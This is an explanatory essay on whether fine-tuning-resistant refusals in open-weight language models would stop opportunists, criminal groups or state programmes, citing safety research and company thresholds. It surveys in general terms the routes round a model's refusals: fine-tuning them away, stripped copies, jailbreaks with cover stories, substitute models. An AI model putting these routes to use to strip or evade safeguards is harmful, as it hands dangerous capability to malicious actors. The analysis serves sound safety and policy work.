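# Which malicious actors fine-tuning-resistant refusals would stop

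## Durable refusals, the three kinds of actor and their routes to a compliant model

A refusal is a language model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests that it has the knowledge to answer. Most chatbots, for example, will decline to help with a nerve agent or ransomware. But when a developer publishes a model for download, anyone can train it further, and a little further training is usually enough to remove the refusals. Some developers and researchers therefore want durable refusals, also called fine-tuning-resistant refusals, which would leave the dangerous knowledge in the model but keep the model from using it, whatever a later owner does.

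Whether durable refusals are worth building depends largely on whom they would stop. Potential misusers range from a lone individual with a laptop to a government weapons programme, and they differ in how easily they could undo a refusal, find another model or train their own. One view is that durable refusals would stop only low-skill people, who pose little risk anyway, while another is that these are the people worth stopping. A more pessimistic view is that durable refusals would stop hardly anyone, because compliant models already circulate.

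### Open weights and ordinary refusals

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a prompt into a reply. The developer arrives at these numbers by training the model on an enormous body of text. This first and most expensive stage, called pre-training, gives the model most of its knowledge, including information the developer would rather it did not pass on.

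With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers and users only exchange messages with the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama and the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5. According to the explainer *The Open-Weight Problem*, a company that serves a closed model can watch for suspicious patterns of use, add filters around the model and prevent users from altering it. A developer that publishes the weights loses these controls by default and cannot recall the weights. An attacker also needs little money to run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that someone who had a leading model's weights and knew its basic structure could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). RAND was writing about theft, but the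 point applies even more to weights that the developer gives away.

Developers teach a model to refuse after pre-training, by training it on examples of good conduct that include refusals. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place. Fine-tuning is further training of this kind on a small set of new examples. Anyone with the weights can do it, so a user can remove the refusals with the same technique the developer used to add them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) report in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that ordinary refusals break down after a handful of fine-tuning steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights. They argued that this is partly because open-weight developers often borrow safeguards designed for closed models, where an attacker controls only the prompt.

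*TamperBench* (2026), a suite of tests for safeguards of this kind, notes that developers who adapt a model for an innocent purpose can wear away its refusals by accident. It counts tampering as successful only if the altered model complies with more harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability. The second condition is there because some altered models agree to everything but are too damaged to be of much practical help. A defence could therefore succeed either by keeping the refusals in place or by ensuring that removing them wrecks the model.

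The question of durability arises wherever an attacker can alter the weights, so it covers stolen closed models as well as published ones.

### What a durable refusal promises

Tamirisa and colleagues framed the aim as a contest. The developer releases a model with a safeguard, and an attacker with full access to the weights then modifies it, within some limit on computing power. The safeguard counts as tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on safety across a broad range of strong attacks. For refusals, the safety score is the share of jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into complying) that fail. The model must also remain useful, because otherwise a developer could win by overwriting the weights with random noise.

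Their method builds rehearsed attacks into the training. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round the training program simulates fine-tuning attacks on the model, measures how far the safeguard has given way, and then adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks would achieve less. In simplified notation, the program looks for the weights θ that minimise

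λ₁ · E[ L_safety(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_ability(θ)

L_safety is large when the safeguard has failed after an attack, E is the average over a sample of attacks, and L_ability is large when the model has lost ordinary skills. The two λs set the weight of each goal. Ordinary refusal training is based only on the model's current behavior, while this method also accounts for how the model would behave after tampering.

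Tamirisa and colleagues had in mind attackers who fine-tune for roughly 1,000 to 5,000 steps, and they tested their safeguards against up to 28 attacks. They excluded attackers willing to use a significant fraction of the compute that pre-training took, because such attackers could train a model without safeguards instead. This limit is reasonable, but it means the safeguards aren't meant to stop the best-resourced actors. Durable refusals are harder for everyone else to remove, though how much harder has to be measured.

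Researchers in this field use the same techniques for two purposes, so their results also need to be read with care. Tamirisa and colleagues trained some models to refuse harmful requests and others to perform badly on hazardous subjects. Their main comparison with earlier methods counted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Failing such a test is different from knowing the answer and declining to give it, so durable poor performance does not establish that durable refusal is possible.

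### Refused knowledge and missing knowledge

A more radical approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data and trained a set of fairly small models (6.9 billion weights each) on the rest. *The Open-Weight Problem* reports that these models scored close to chance on tests of hazardous biology but kept their general abilities. They still scored well below an unfiltered model after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant documents. The filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

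In theory, missing knowledge is a harder obstacle for a novice than a refusal. An attacker who removes a refusal recovers everything the model learned in pre-training, without having to understand any of it. If the knowledge is missing, the attacker has to find the right documents and train the model on them, which takes computing time and some understanding of the subject.

Filtering has a gap too, though, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem. Human experts search the web for answers in their own subject better than laypeople do, so an ignorant model may well search worse than a knowledgeable one, but the paper reports no known direct test of this in large models. A durable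 refusal would cover this gap if it held, because the model would decline the request wherever the information came from, but if it failed, the attacker would have all of the model's knowledge at once.

### Three kinds of actor

Three kinds of actor matter here. A low-skill opportunist is a person or small group with little money and no machine-learning or specialist attack skill. An organised criminal group seeks profit and can pay for computing, services and staff. A state programme is a government's military, intelligence or weapons effort, or a group working for one.

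The division is a trimmed version of one used by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In January 2024 the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* sorted attackers into three classes by intent, skill and resources. The top class was highly capable states, which had ample resources and strong skills in both AI and hacking. The second was capable states, organised crime groups and companies that sell to states, all of them skilled at hacking but short of some resources. The lowest was less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause. This class had novice skills and limited means. The NCSC rated the intent of the top two classes as high and described that of the lowest as opportunistic.

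The forecasts in that document ran only to 2025. Its successor of May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, made a distinction between actors that matters more for durable refusals. It predicted that only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations in the near term, while most other groups would use or repurpose commercial and open models. The latest assessment in the series, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), extends the projections to 2028. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the agency thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will use AI routinely in cyber operations by that year.

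RAND's scale is finer and has the advantage of money figures. It grades single operations by what they can draw on. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuse the five levels from RAND's 2024 study unchanged:

| RAND level | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
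| 2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders |
| 4 | 100 people with varied experience, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

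RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, each including the capacities of those below it. The low-skill opportunist belongs at level 1, often near the bottom. Organised criminal groups are at level 3 and state programmes at levels 4 and 5. The lone professional at level 2 fits none of the three kinds well, but is closer to the criminal group in skill and to the opportunist in money.

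Both classifications are limited because they measure hacking skill. A trained microbiologist who can't code is a level 1 attacker on RAND's scale, but could be far more dangerous than a criminal syndicate that wants a biological weapon. Skill at altering models is separate from both hacking skill and subject expertise. A machine-learning engineer could strip a model's refusals in an evening and have no idea what to ask it.

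Subject to that caution, the next table gives a first estimate of what each kind of actor can do. The entries are inferences from the budgets and the NCSC's judgements.

| Actor | Fine-tune a model | Train a capable model from scratch | Obtain another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill opportunist | Rarely without help | No | Yes, if it is free or cheap and easy to run |
| Organised criminal group | Yes, with its own or hired skill | Narrow tools perhaps; a leading general model, no | Yes, including paid and illicit access |
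| State programme | Yes | The richest states, yes; others doubtful | Yes, including by theft |

The column on training needs some explanation. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Either sum is far beyond the budget of a level 3 operation and also exceeds that of a level 4 one, although a state can fund a standing programme from other budgets. The cost of reaching any fixed standard of performance falls quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the necessary computing about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace has continued, a model as good as the original GPT-4 would now take about a fiftieth of the computing and cost roughly $2 million to train. A rich criminal group might just be able to afford that, but it would have little reason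 to train one because it could download a much better model for free.

Actors in one class can also supply those in another, so an opportunist's own skills are a poor guide to the tools they can get. In 2024 the NCSC thought it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. In 2025 it expected skilled criminals to work on bypassing available models' safeguards and to offer the results "as a service" to novices.

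### Six routes to the same end

Someone who meets a refusal in an open-weight model has six ways to go on.

1. Remove the refusal oneself, by fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to do this, and locates the concern with highly motivated malicious actors.
2. Get a stripped copy, a version of the model whose refusals somebody else has already removed. Such copies of existing models are free to download, according to *The Open-Weight Problem*, and using one takes no skill in altering models.
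3. Talk the intact model round, with a cover story or some other jailbreak. This leaves the safeguard where it is and gets past it. With an open-weight model the attacker can keep trying in private, without a provider that might notice and close the account.
4. Use another model. This may be an open-weight model with weaker refusals, a closed model through an account that someone resells, or a criminal service built on either.
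5. Train a model of one's own without refusals.
6. Do without AI.

Durability directly affects only one of these routes, removing the refusal oneself. It can also cut off the supply of copies with the refusal removed, but only if nobody who succeeds in removing it is willing to share the result. It does not in itself prevent the use of cover stories, because a well-chosen lie can still get past a refusal that withstands any amount of fine-tuning. It has no effect on the use of other models, home-made models or old-fashioned methods.

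Doing without AI deserves more attention than it usually gets. Constantin reports that most successful attacks in the NCSC's review year to August 2026 still relied on familiar methods such as known software flaws, stolen credentials and tricking people. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four well-known ways. The attackers may still have used a model, since a chatbot can write a phishing email as well as a person can. But the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges AI unlikely to change what hostile actors are after and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Without AI, much cybercrime would therefore probably continue more slowly, but the loss would be much greater for someone who could not have attempted the attack alone.

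### What counts as stopping someone

None of these sources defines what it means for a durable refusal to stop an actor. As a working definition, a durable refusal stops an actor only if it closes the route the actor would have used, and every other route is either beyond the actor's means or much worse for the purpose. A route is much worse if it offers much less uplift, which is the added chance of success that a model's help gives an attacker over what they could do without it. If the best remaining route offers nearly the same chance of success, the refusal has not stopped the actor, because potential victims are in nearly as much danger as before.

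Refusals can have lesser effects that are easy to confuse with stopping an actor. A refusal delays an actor who gets the same help later, and raises costs for one who pays more and goes ahead. It diverts an actor who switches to another model or method and loses little by doing so. These effects can still be useful. A delay may give defenders time to repair a flaw, and higher costs may make a low-margin fraud unprofitable, which would stop the criminals who depended on it.

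Suppose an opportunist wants to write ransomware and would have downloaded a copy of the strongest open-weight model with its refusals stripped out, but the refusals are durable and no such copy exists. The opportunist can still download a stripped copy of last year's model. If that model is good enough for the job, durability has diverted them. Durability has stopped them if the older model isn't good enough, cover stories fail, and no affordable criminal service is available. A criminal group in the same position might hire an engineer, in which case durability would have delayed it by a few weeks.

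The definition also limits how much can be credited to durability. A durable refusal adds nothing against people who give up when a model refuses a harmful request, because an ordinary refusal already stops them. The definition counts only people who would have got past an ordinary refusal, by their own work or somebody else's, but could not get past a durable one. Even they may only be delayed, since another developer can publish an equally capable model with ordinary refusals a few months later.

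## The view that durability stops only people who posed little risk

On one view, the people whom a durable refusal would stop and an ordinary one would not are hardly worth worrying about, because whatever makes a person dangerous also helps them get a compliant model. This is a selection argument: it holds that durable refusals select the wrong people to stop. Its strongest form has two premises and two conclusions:

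1. Serious harm takes money, specialist skill or equipment as well as a model.
2. Anyone who has these can also pay for removal, find another model or train one.
3. A durable refusal therefore stops only people who lack the means for serious harm.
4. Those people would have failed to cause serious harm even with a compliant model.

A group that wants to carry out a biological attack has to pay for the laboratory work of making the agent and turning it into a weapon. If removing a model's refusals cost $10,000, that would add little to the group's budget and might well not deter it. Someone who could not find $10,000 probably could not have paid for the laboratory work either.

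The harm that durable refusals prevent is roughly the sum of s × u × h over all potential attackers, where s is the probability that durability stops a particular actor, u is the uplift that a compliant model would give that actor, and h is the harm that a successful attack would do. In these terms, the selection argument is that s is close to zero wherever u × h is large. A few exceptions would make little difference to the argument unless one of them could cause a catastrophe.

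### Does serious harm take more than a model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that information is the easy part of bioterrorism, and that it is harder to obtain raw materials, grow cells in a laboratory without killing them or infecting oneself, and spread the pathogen. They concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output.

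The historical record gives this view some support. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, laboratories and members with science degrees. Yet according to the blog post *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, a reconstruction led by the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig counted at least six attempted biological attacks by the cult between 1990 and 1995, all of which failed.

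Aum's failures also show where the premise is weak. The cult had money and equipment but lacked practical know-how, the only one of the three that a model might supply. A model cannot provide a laboratory, though its advice may make one cheaper to set up. The premise should therefore hold longest for attacks that depend on scarce materials and hands-on work. It should fail earliest in cybercrime, where an attacker needs little equipment beyond a computer and the main difference between a novice and a professional is skill.

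AI developers already have doubts about the premise in biology. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level of biological capability if it meaningfully increases novices' ability to create known biological threats. OpenAI was already treating one of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in 2025. Only trials with people can show whether real novices would succeed, but the rating means that OpenAI no longer relied on novices' lack of skill to keep them harmless.

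The strength of the selection argument also depends on how much harm counts as serious. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks extremists' use of technology, has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, and has linked them to more than 70 deaths. The count does not establish how many of these people would have died anyway. But an attack that kills a few people can take very little money or skill, so a lack of means does little to prevent one. The selection argument is therefore more convincing for mass-casualty weapons than for smaller-scale violence, although a compliant model may add little to a simple attack that the attacker could have managed alone.

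### Can dangerous people always get a compliant model?

Researchers who design durable safeguards have long accepted that they cannot stop the richest attackers. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) set the goal of making harmful fine-tuning so expensive that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". No safeguard can cost an attacker more than training a comparable model without one.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) turned the idea into formal conditions. In simplified notation, let f(t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps of the attacker's training, and φ the greatest harmfulness that the developer will accept. The paper distinguishes two standards:

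- Strong resistance: f(t) ≤ φ for every t, however long the attacker trains.
- Weak resistance: f(t) ≤ φ for every t up to some limit T, which the developer tries to push beyond the attacker's budget.

Weak resistance stops only attackers who can't afford the fine-tuning needed to overcome it, much as the selection argument says. Strong resistance would hold against any amount of fine-tuning, but attackers able to train a model from scratch could still bypass it. The paper leaves stopping them to compute governance (controls on access to computing power) and assumes that the cost of training a model will keep most attackers from doing so.

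More recent papers make the same concession. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested their defence against low-budget attackers with a single graphics card and a small set of harmful examples. They accept that someone with far greater resources could train or repurpose a separate model, making protection of the released one "less relevant". *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a paper on image generators, also excludes attackers who train a replacement on the original model's outputs, because no defence inside the weights could prevent that even in principle.

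These concessions are not enough to support the selection argument, because an actor can be rich enough to do serious harm and still be far too poor to train a leading model. Wallace and colleagues assumed such an actor when they estimated the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Their adversary has machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. A reader commenting on the essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) gave North Korea as a similar example, since it probably could not train a frontier model but might manage large-scale fine-tuning.

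For actors in this middle group, the premise is true only if they can afford removal or another available model is good enough. If a developer made removal nearly as expensive as training a model from scratch, many of them could not afford it and would have to rely on substitutes. The selection argument therefore depends partly on how weak durable refusals are now. The cost of training from scratch, which limits how expensive removal can be, is also falling.

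Supporters of open-weight models tend to stress that malicious actors can find substitutes. Alexander reports their slogan that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", meaning that bad people will get open-weight models whatever the rules are. This argument against bans applies equally to a safeguard that only some developers adopt.

### Skill in one field and skill in another

Money can pay for a laboratory or an engineer, but expertise in one field is harder to turn into other resources. A durable refusal could stop a trained biologist who cannot alter a model but has most of the other means to cause serious harm, which is a counterexample to the selection argument.

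Starting to fine-tune is harder for the biologist than continuing. *Deep Ignorance* makes this point about its own safeguard, data filtering. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the computing power, code and expertise to run more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little. Good training data may be a tighter constraint, since the test materials and documents used in that study cost over $200,000 to make. But that constraint matters mainly when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. For refusals, the largest obstacle may be getting a first fine-tuning run to work, and a safeguard that only lengthens the run would do little to stop anyone who has got that far.

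The biologist could hire an engineer to do it. This adds some risk of exposure, although the engineer need not know what the model is for, since people want unrestricted models for many harmless reasons.

The skill could also come from an AI agent, a model that can run programs and carry out a long task by itself. *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM*, published in December 2025 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of models, describes how an agent could take over a fine-tuning job. The agent chose the hardware, submitted the job to rented computers, monitored it and published the finished model.

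Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, measured how well agents do this kind of work without human help. They gave each agent a small model that had only been pre-trained, one high-end graphics card for ten hours, internet access and a test on which to improve the model's score, but no suggested method. The original models averaged 7.5% across seven tests. The best agent raised this to 23.2%, while the developers' own finished versions scored 51.1%. A later version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent.

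Those averages overstate what the agents' training added, because putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the original models to 18.1% without any further training. But the agents did much better on some narrow tasks. One of them trained a Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, against 67% for Google's own version. The agents also improved quickly. One built on a model from September 2025 averaged 9.9%, and one built on a stronger model from the same family, released two months later, averaged 17.1%.

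Removing refusals is also a narrow task, so the agents' average scores probably understate how useful they would be for it. But Rank and colleagues did not test refusal removal, and their models had no durable safeguards. The results make it plausible that a biologist with no machine-learning skill could get an agent to do routine fine-tuning, but defeating a well-designed durable refusal could be much harder.

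### Displacement, deterrence and discouragement

Another weakness of the selection argument is that attackers who can remove the refusals may not do so. An attacker with $10,000 to spend on removal may still decide that it is not worth the trouble.

Criminologists have debated a similar point for decades. Critics of locks, cameras and other measures that reduce opportunities for crime often object that offenders will go elsewhere. Criminologists call this displacement, and it corresponds to an attacker switching from one model to another. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding crime displacement*, proposed analysing displacement through the opportunities, drawbacks and benefits of each kind of crime.

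Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), distinguish displacement from two ways a measure can make offenders hold back. Deterrence works through fear of arrest, while discouragement makes a crime more effort than it is worth, even if the risk of arrest stays the same. People can run an open-weight model in private, so a durable refusal does not raise their risk of arrest. It can discourage or displace attackers, but it has little power to deter them.

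Clarke and Weisburd expect displacement where another crime offers roughly the same benefits without disproportionately more risk or effort. They cite the fall in motorcycle thefts in Germany after the country made helmets compulsory. Thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise substantially, perhaps because neither offers the same thrill. The POP Center's *Step 12* cites a Dutch review of 55 studies, of which 22 found no displacement and none found as much crime displaced as prevented. But displacement does happen when the alternative is easy. When New York police put special teams into drug-dealing neighbourhoods in the early 1990s, the dealers moved from the kerb into the foyers of apartment buildings.

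An attacker who meets a durable refusal looks more like the New York dealers than the German motorcycle thieves. The attacker may only need to download another model that can do much the same things, so the low rates of displacement for street crime are probably a poor guide to how often attackers would switch models. The research is better evidence against the assumption that capable offenders always persist. The POP Center argues that even professional bank robbers would commit fewer robberies if the work became harder and riskier.

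*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* makes a similar point about bioterrorism. Its author guesses that filtering out virology data, or training a model to lose that knowledge, could cut the risk from open-weight models by a factor of two or three. Attackers could undo either measure by fine-tuning, but that would be annoying and might leave them with a worse model. If the guess is roughly right, though it concerns missing knowledge rather than refusals, a safeguard can matter even when any attacker could remove it, and inconvenience reduces risk more than the selection argument implies.

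### A model that helps with both the attack and the removal

The most serious problem for the selection argument is that a model could make a novice dangerous. Novices count as harmless under the argument because they start with little money and no relevant skill. If a model supplies the missing skill, a durable refusal that stopped them would prevent serious harm.

But a model capable enough to make a novice dangerous may also be capable enough to help that novice remove the refusals. This is an inference from the fact that general-purpose models have been improving at science, hacking and machine-learning work at the same time, not an experimental result. In the terms used earlier, better models raise u for the novice by helping more with the attack, and lower s by helping more with removal. The product s × u is small when models are weak and may be small again when they are very strong.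 Durable refusals would do the most good against novices while models are between these two levels.

The length of this interval depends partly on whether AI can give dangerous help with biology before it can help remove refusals. When OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, Wallace and colleagues wrote that self-improvement, the company's category for AI that advances AI research, was not close to that level. This suggests that dangerous help with biology came first. But removing an ordinary refusal takes far less skill than advancing AI research, so the interval for ordinary refusals may have been short or absent. A durable refusal could lengthen it by making removal a research problem rather than a routine job.

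A novice could also get help from a model other than the one whose refusals they want to remove. Many businesses routinely fine-tune models, so an agent that refuses anything to do with weapons may still help with fine-tuning. A novice could therefore gain the ability to remove refusals before any model was willing to provide the skills for an attack, which would shorten the period in which durable refusals are useful.

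Even with an expert assistant, a novice would still have to rent machines to alter and run a very large model. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that a model with 2.8 trillion weights is too large for an individual to run at home. A small model would not require rented machines, but it would probably be less help with the attack.

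## The view that low-skill people are the ones worth stopping

Someone can accept that capable attackers will get around durable refusals and still think the refusals are worth building. On this view, a model is most useful to people with little knowledge of their own, such people far outnumber capable groups, and even small obstacles deter many of them.

### Whom the developers have in mind

Tamirisa's co-author Mantas Mazeika, of the Center for AI Safety, explained the motive for tamper-resistant training in an October 2024 talk published by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. Mazeika said open-weight models spread the benefits of AI and help safety research, but warned that releasing a model on the internet gives it to everyone, "including terrorist groups and death cults".

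The examples don't fit the low-skill case very well, since Aum Shinrikyo was a death cult with money and trained scientists. The word "everyone" matters more, because a developer that publishes weights cannot choose who receives them, and even a tiny proportion of malicious users could be many people. Few of them would have enough money to defeat the team's safeguards.

Tamirisa and colleagues also argued that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and might breach it if malicious people can easily adapt their models to do critical damage. A precaution can be reasonable without stopping everyone, so this argument doesn't depend on stopping the most capable attackers.

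In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe safeguards inside the model as the first line of defence. They would add better protection for potential targets, such as power grids, and common standards for which models developers may release. They acknowledge criticism that tamper-resistant designs either weaken useful abilities or fail to withstand attack, but think it "far too early to dismiss their efficacy". Their view is a reason to fund more research, but it is not evidence that the safeguards work.

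### Why a novice might gain most

A model mainly makes experts faster at what they can already do, but it may let novices do things they otherwise couldn't. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that sufficiently capable models "could raise novices to the level of experts" in making known chemical or biological weapons. The company's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest model at the time, give some support to the claim about experts. Specialists who questioned the model about new biological threats generally agreed that it made research faster and broader, but it did not consistently produce original ideas.

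This reasoning weakens as models overtake experts. On a virology test that included images, Opus 4.6 scored about 48%, while human experts scored 22%. Specialists can also learn from a model that good, and they are better able than novices to notice its mistakes and carry out its advice. Finding out whether novices gain the most therefore requires trials with people.

Novices can sometimes manage difficult technical work from written instructions. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They use the case to question the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually gain by doing a job. But growing and spreading a pathogen is a different task from making an explosive, so this case is limited evidence about biological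 weapons.

### Company thresholds for help to novices

Leading developers already treat help to novices as dangerous in its own right. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. Their main thresholds for misuse are roughly as follows:

| Policy and subject | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
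|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Lets a well-resourced team develop and use a new weapon without the world-leading specialists it would otherwise need |
| OpenAI, chemical and biological weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without human intervention |
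| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a larger scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal, without human help |

The Anthropic policy is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on a page last updated on 2 December. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company is replacing it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced in August that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it classed a model in *Path to Astra* as having reached the higher cybersecurity threshold.

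Anthropic and OpenAI both use "novice" to mean someone with a basic background in a relevant subject. Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Many people with such degrees would still count as low-skill opportunists, since they have little money and no specialist attack skill. But a threshold defined by how much a model helps science graduates is weak evidence about people with no scientific education.

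OpenAI's framework justifies its lower biological threshold partly by linking it to more likely and more frequent attacks by non-state groups using known agents. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some of its next models to reach this threshold and called the concern "novice uplift". Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out such uplift, and described the decision as precautionary.

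OpenAI does not mention novices in its cybersecurity thresholds, but a user would need little skill to use a model that could carry out a whole attack from a general instruction. At the higher level, OpenAI's concerns include catastrophe caused by a single actor.

Both policies support the claim that novices are worth stopping, but they are weak evidence that durable refusals would stop them. Anthropic relies heavily on filters that check requests and answers on its servers, and on vetting the users it exempts from those filters. Someone running an open-weight model at home can avoid both.

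### Expected harm as a sum

The argument from numbers is easier to assess as a sum over classes of attacker:

expected harm = Σ (N × a × p × D)

For each class, N is the number of actors, a is the chance that one of them attempts an attack, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage done by a success. Multiplying N by a gives the expected number of attempts. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation:

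| Class | Expected attempts | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Skilled | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 |

A skilled attempt is 500 times as likely to succeed as a low-skill one, but there are 500 times as many low-skill attempts, so each class produces one expected success. If a durable refusal blocks 90% of the low-skill attempts at random and none of the skilled ones, it prevents 0.9 of the two expected successes, or 45%. If it blocks only 10% of the low-skill attempts, it prevents 5%.

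These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the share of total expected harm that the refusal would prevent. In every row except the second, a successful attack does the same damage whichever class carries it out.

| Assumption | 90% of low-skill attempts blocked | 10% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 45% | 5% |
| Skilled attacks do 100 times the damage | 0.9% | 0.1% |
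| A better model makes low-skill attempts ten times as likely to succeed | 82% | 9% |
| Blocked attackers keep half their chance of success by working without a model | 22.5% | 2.5% |

If skilled attacks do 100 times the damage, they account for 100 of the 101 units of expected harm. Stopping just one of the 20 skilled attempts would prevent about 5% of the total expected harm, more than five times as much as blocking 90% of the low-skill attempts. The refusal still prevents an expected 0.9 low-skill attacks, which may make it worthwhile even though the larger danger remains.

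The extra damage that skilled attackers would do probably depends on the weapon. A contagious pathogen would spread the same way whoever released it, so a novice who managed to make one could do as much damage as an expert using the same agent. This is one reason Anthropic prioritizes biological weapons with pandemic potential, even if few people try to make them. It thinks chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give others a chance to notice them. A skilled group might also develop a new agent worse than any known one. Anthropic expects the potential damage to be greater still in that case, but considers the whole sequence of events highly unlikely.

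The chance that a novice would succeed is also very uncertain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's lower biological threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% or 100% of novices to create a threat. If 10,000 novices tried and everyone the model enabled succeeded, those figures would mean one success or 10,000. Two people could therefore agree that a model had crossed the threshold and still disagree greatly about how much harm a durable refusal might prevent.

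### Whom small obstacles turn away

The example assumes that the refusal blocks low-skill attempts at random, but the selection argument also applies within the low-skill class, because a small obstacle is more likely to turn away people who were not trying very hard. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 low-skill attempts are casual and together produce 0.1 expected successes, while the other 1,000 are determined and produce 0.9. A refusal that turned away all the casual attackers would block 90% of low-skill attempts but prevent only 5% of all successes, the same as blocking 10% of low-skill attempts at random.

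Determination might matter so much because Anthropic expects non-experts planning a biological attack to need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months. Anthropic is therefore less concerned about jailbreaks that work only briefly or make a model's answers much worse, because they would not support a long project. An attacker using a closed model has to keep getting past its safeguards throughout this period.

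An attacker who
removes an open-weight model's refusals once can then get as many answers as they want. Someone prepared to spend months on a weapon may not be put off by an extra day or even a week of work on the model. To stop such a person, removing the refusals would have to be beyond their ability or damage the model badly enough to impair every later answer. Refusals that are merely tedious to remove are more likely to stop impulsive attacks, for which a model may add little anyway.

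Anthropic also gives particular attention to methods that an attacker can find with an ordinary internet search. It thinks attackers are less likely to discover a good jailbreak alone, or to buy one and risk detection. Ease of access therefore matters even among people with serious intentions. But according to the same report, many effective public jailbreaks work on most models that rely on refusals without filters, so a durable refusal would not stop a novice who copied one.

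### False confidence and other layers of defence

A barrier that stops novices could do harm if it made developers or regulators think a model was safe against everyone. A developer might publish a more capable model than it otherwise would, and a regulator might accept durable refusals as sufficient protection. Skilled attackers would then have a more capable model to misuse, even though novices would find it harder to misuse.

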